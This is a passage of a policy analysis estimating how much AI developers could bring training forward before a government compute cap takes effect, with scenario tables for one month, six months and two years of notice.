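The loss from failed runs could exceed a fifth of the extra compute. The chips that are easiest to move to a large run are those used for experiments, but many of those experiments test which ideas will work in a large run, so moving the chips raises the risk of failure. A company that cut its experiments sharply could finish a very large model that is worse than a smaller one trained with more care. A shortage of data would also reduce the gain from moving chips. Generating training data uses chips too, so a developer that had not stored enough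 data before the announcement could not give every spare chip to the final run.

Training methods are improving, so a model trained before the deadline would use older ones. This makes early training less valuable but doesn't slow it down. The 4.3-month figure in the table is based on the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite.

Developers could also move chips from serving customers to training, but this would be expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on serving and earned $16.3 billion in revenue. Moving a tenth of its serving capacity to final training runs might have lost it about $1.6 billion in revenue and increased the compute for those runs by only about two-fifths. Moving a tenth of the chips used for experiments and other research would have increased it by nine-tenths without affecting customers. These estimates assume that final runs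 took a tenth of Anthropic's research and training compute, and that revenue would have fallen in proportion to serving capacity.

Anthropic would probably find even a small cut in service difficult, since demand from its customers already exceeds what it can supply. Its contracts may also require it to keep serving some of them. A government could also stop developers from diverting chips to training by setting minimum shares of compute for other uses during the notice period. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might have to use 70 per cent of their compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. That would leave 5 per cent for everything else, about the share that OpenAI seems to have used for final training runs alone in 2025.

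Electricity and construction limit how quickly a developer can add chips of its own. OpenAI's data centres used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, but companies arrange such growth well in advance. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A developer given six months' notice of a cap would have to rely mostly on chips it had already ordered.

Announcing a cap in advance might get some AI chips running sooner. At the end of 2025, chips equivalent to between 4 million and 8 million H100s had left the manufacturers but were not yet operating. But the cloud company CoreWeave had already cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks during 2025, so faster installation may not add much more.

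A single company can increase its supply of chips more, and more quickly, by renting. Final training runs use such a small part of a developer's fleet that 5 per cent more chips makes a noticeable difference to them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire SpaceXAI data centre, which held about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If Anthropic's fleet had quadrupled by the end of the year, the data centre would be about 6 per cent of it.

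Developers can't all use the same chips at once. OpenAI rents most of its computing power under long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and other customers presumably want to keep theirs too. Rental prices had already risen by about 30 per cent by May 2026. Companies that rent out chips might also want them back. SpaceXAI, which rents chips to Anthropic, trains its own models. Either company can end their largest agreement on 90 days' notice once the initial periods finish in early 2027. If a government announced a cap after that, SpaceXAI could reclaim the chips to train its own model before the cap took effect.

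### The largest single model

A compute cap limits the size of each model, and the total amount of training is a poor guide to that size. Suppose a developer normally divides the compute it uses for final training runs each year equally among five models. If it put all of that compute into one model, that model would use five times as much as usual, without any increase in total training. Or the developer could train ten models of the usual size before the deadline, which would double the total without producing a larger model.

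Most training compute goes to large models. Kumar and Manning found that in 2023 about 90 per cent of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. Gemini Ultra used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 37 per cent of the total for all the models in their data. For other years, they put the largest model's share at between 5 and 50 per cent. They forecast that developers worldwide would release about 15 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. If those releases were spread evenly, six months of normal training would correspond to seven or eight such models.

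The size of a single model depends on how many chips a developer uses and for how long. The length of training runs has been growing by about 1.4 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, and could reach a full year by around 2029. Extending that trend backwards implies runs of a little over four months in 2026. This estimate is rough, since the 90 per cent range for when runs reach a full year is 2026 to 2036. Epoch AI's data on a broader set of models going back to 2010 shows slower growth, of about 1.2 times a year.

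To train for longer, a developer has to start earlier, with the chips and methods available at the time, and a rival that starts later with better ones may overtake it. Epoch AI bases its estimate of the longest worthwhile run on this kind of progress in hardware and software. Under a cap, the developer can't start after the deadline, so it must decide how long before the deadline to begin.

If it fixes the number of chips on the day it starts, and that number is a constant share of a fleet that grows *G*-fold a year, then a run of *L* years ending at the deadline uses compute in proportion to

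L × G^−L.

The best starting date is *L* = 1 / ln *G* years before the deadline, where *G* is the factor by which compute grows each year. If compute grows fourfold a year, that is 8.7 months before the deadline. If the compute needed for a given ability also falls by two-thirds each year, it is only 4.8 months. Either way, a developer with two years' notice would spend much of that time waiting to start.

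A run of 8.7 months would use only about 26 per cent more compute than an ordinary four-month run. A developer that could add new chips throughout a two-year run would use about 3.2 times as much compute as in the four-month run, but it would have done the early part with outdated methods.

A developer could also give the run a larger share of its chips. After GPT‑5, Epoch AI noted that companies had kept building data centres while the size of single runs had grown more slowly, which leaves room for much larger runs. The chips can be in different buildings, since OpenAI and Google have both trained large models across several clusters.

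### How willing developers would be

The formula shows what a developer could do if it tripled its final runs, but not whether it would triple them. The tax cases are more useful for that question. People often moved far less than they could have, though wind developers in 2012 went to great trouble to get a large credit.

Developers facing a cap would have more to gain from acting early than most taxpayers do, and a few executives at each could make the decision. But developers already choose to spend far more on experiments than on final runs, presumably because they expect this to produce better models. They would have to change that judgement to shift spending to final runs before the deadline. They might easily do so if the cap banned all large runs but left experiments alone, since they could postpone the experiments until after the deadline. The harder it is to train a good model without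 those experiments, the less reason they would have to postpone them.

The tax cases can't show how much training is physically possible, because developers have no reserve of unused chip time comparable to the unsold gains that investors held in 1986. Many taxpayers also waited until the last few weeks to act, which would leave a developer too little time to complete a normal training run.

### Scenarios for one month, six months and two years

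The scenarios below assume fourfold growth in compute. In the low case, the developer prepares for a month, then raises the share of compute going to final runs to one and a half times its normal level. In the middle case, it triples that share after two weeks, and in the high case, it raises it to five times the normal level immediately. If final runs normally take a tenth of Anthropic's research and training compute, even the high case would use only half of that compute and none of the chips that serve customers. The increases count only compute that ends up in a finished model, so a developer that expected some runs to fail would have to set aside more.

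These are judgements about what is plausible, informed by the figures above. They are not forecasts, and they have no probabilities attached.

| Notice | Low | Middle | High | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | None | 0.9 months | 3.1 months | Whether a run is already under way |
| Six months | 1.7 months | 5.7 months | 9.5 months | How many chips move from experiments to final runs |
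| Two years | 3.3 months | 9.1 months | 13.5 months | Growth in total compute |

The next table shows the compute used to train the largest model, as a multiple of what the developer would normally have used. It assumes that the developer normally trains one large model at a time for four months, and gives all the extra chips to that model. For the longer notice periods, it also assumes that the number of chips stays fixed during each run, and it compares each run with a normal one that ends on the same day.

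| Notice | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.75 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Six months | 1.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Two years | 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.3 |

**With one month's notice**, a developer would have to work with whatever it was already training. The low and middle cases for the largest model assume that a run is halfway through when the government announces the cap. Without extra chips, the developer would have to stop after three months of a four-month run, with a smaller model than it had planned. Tripling the chips for the last two weeks would be just enough to make up the difference. The high case assumes that the run has only a month left and that the developer gives it five times as many chips for that month.

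Because the period is so short, raising growth from twofold to fivefold lowers the result in the middle case by less than a tenth of a month. The announcement date could matter much more. Anthropic had postponed its next pre-training run from November 2026 to January 2027, so a cap announced in early December and effective a month later would have left it with no run under way to speed up. It could have started the run at once, but with a quarter of the usual time and less of the security work for which it had delayed the run.

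The figures above are for a rule that requires training to end by the effective date. If the rule instead exempted any run begun by then, a month might be long enough to start several.

**Six months' notice** is long enough to prepare and complete a full run, so the middle case rises from less than one month of training to nearly six. Tax cases that needed only paperwork showed little sign of such a gain from longer notice. Within the range considered here, the result depends mainly on how far the developer is willing to cut back its experiments.

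In the middle case, the largest model would use 3.5 times the normal amount of compute. If the compute of the largest models normally quadruples each year, that model would be about eleven months ahead of schedule. Amodei wrote in his November essay that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). An eleven-month lead in compute doesn't guarantee an equal lead in ability, but the comparison suggests why a company might not want to wait while its competitors train ahead of the cap.

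For the middle case, suppose Anthropic had 4.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and normally used about 310,000 of them for final runs. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in four months. The enlarged model would need more than 4 × 10^27. At 25 per cent of peak speed, both figures would be more than a third lower.

With two years' notice, total training would be higher than with shorter notice, but the largest model would hardly change, because the developer would still start its biggest run in the last nine months or so. It could train other models before then, but would have little reason to. A developer that tripled its final runs for only the last nine months would still move about seven of the nine months of training in the middle case.

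The growth rate of compute now makes a large difference. In the middle case, the developer moves about 16 months of training if its compute doubles each year, but only 8 months if it grows fivefold each year. Slower growth raises the number because the early training replaces later training that would have been smaller. Such a slowdown is possible. OpenAI's plans imply that its electrical capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year to the end of 2027, after tripling in each of the previous two years. Global spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and companies can't double that spending many more times.

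Two years would also be long enough to order extra chips and have them running before the deadline, which could push the largest model above the range in the table. A developer would hesitate to order chips it couldn't use for large runs after the deadline, unless it expected to need them to serve customers.
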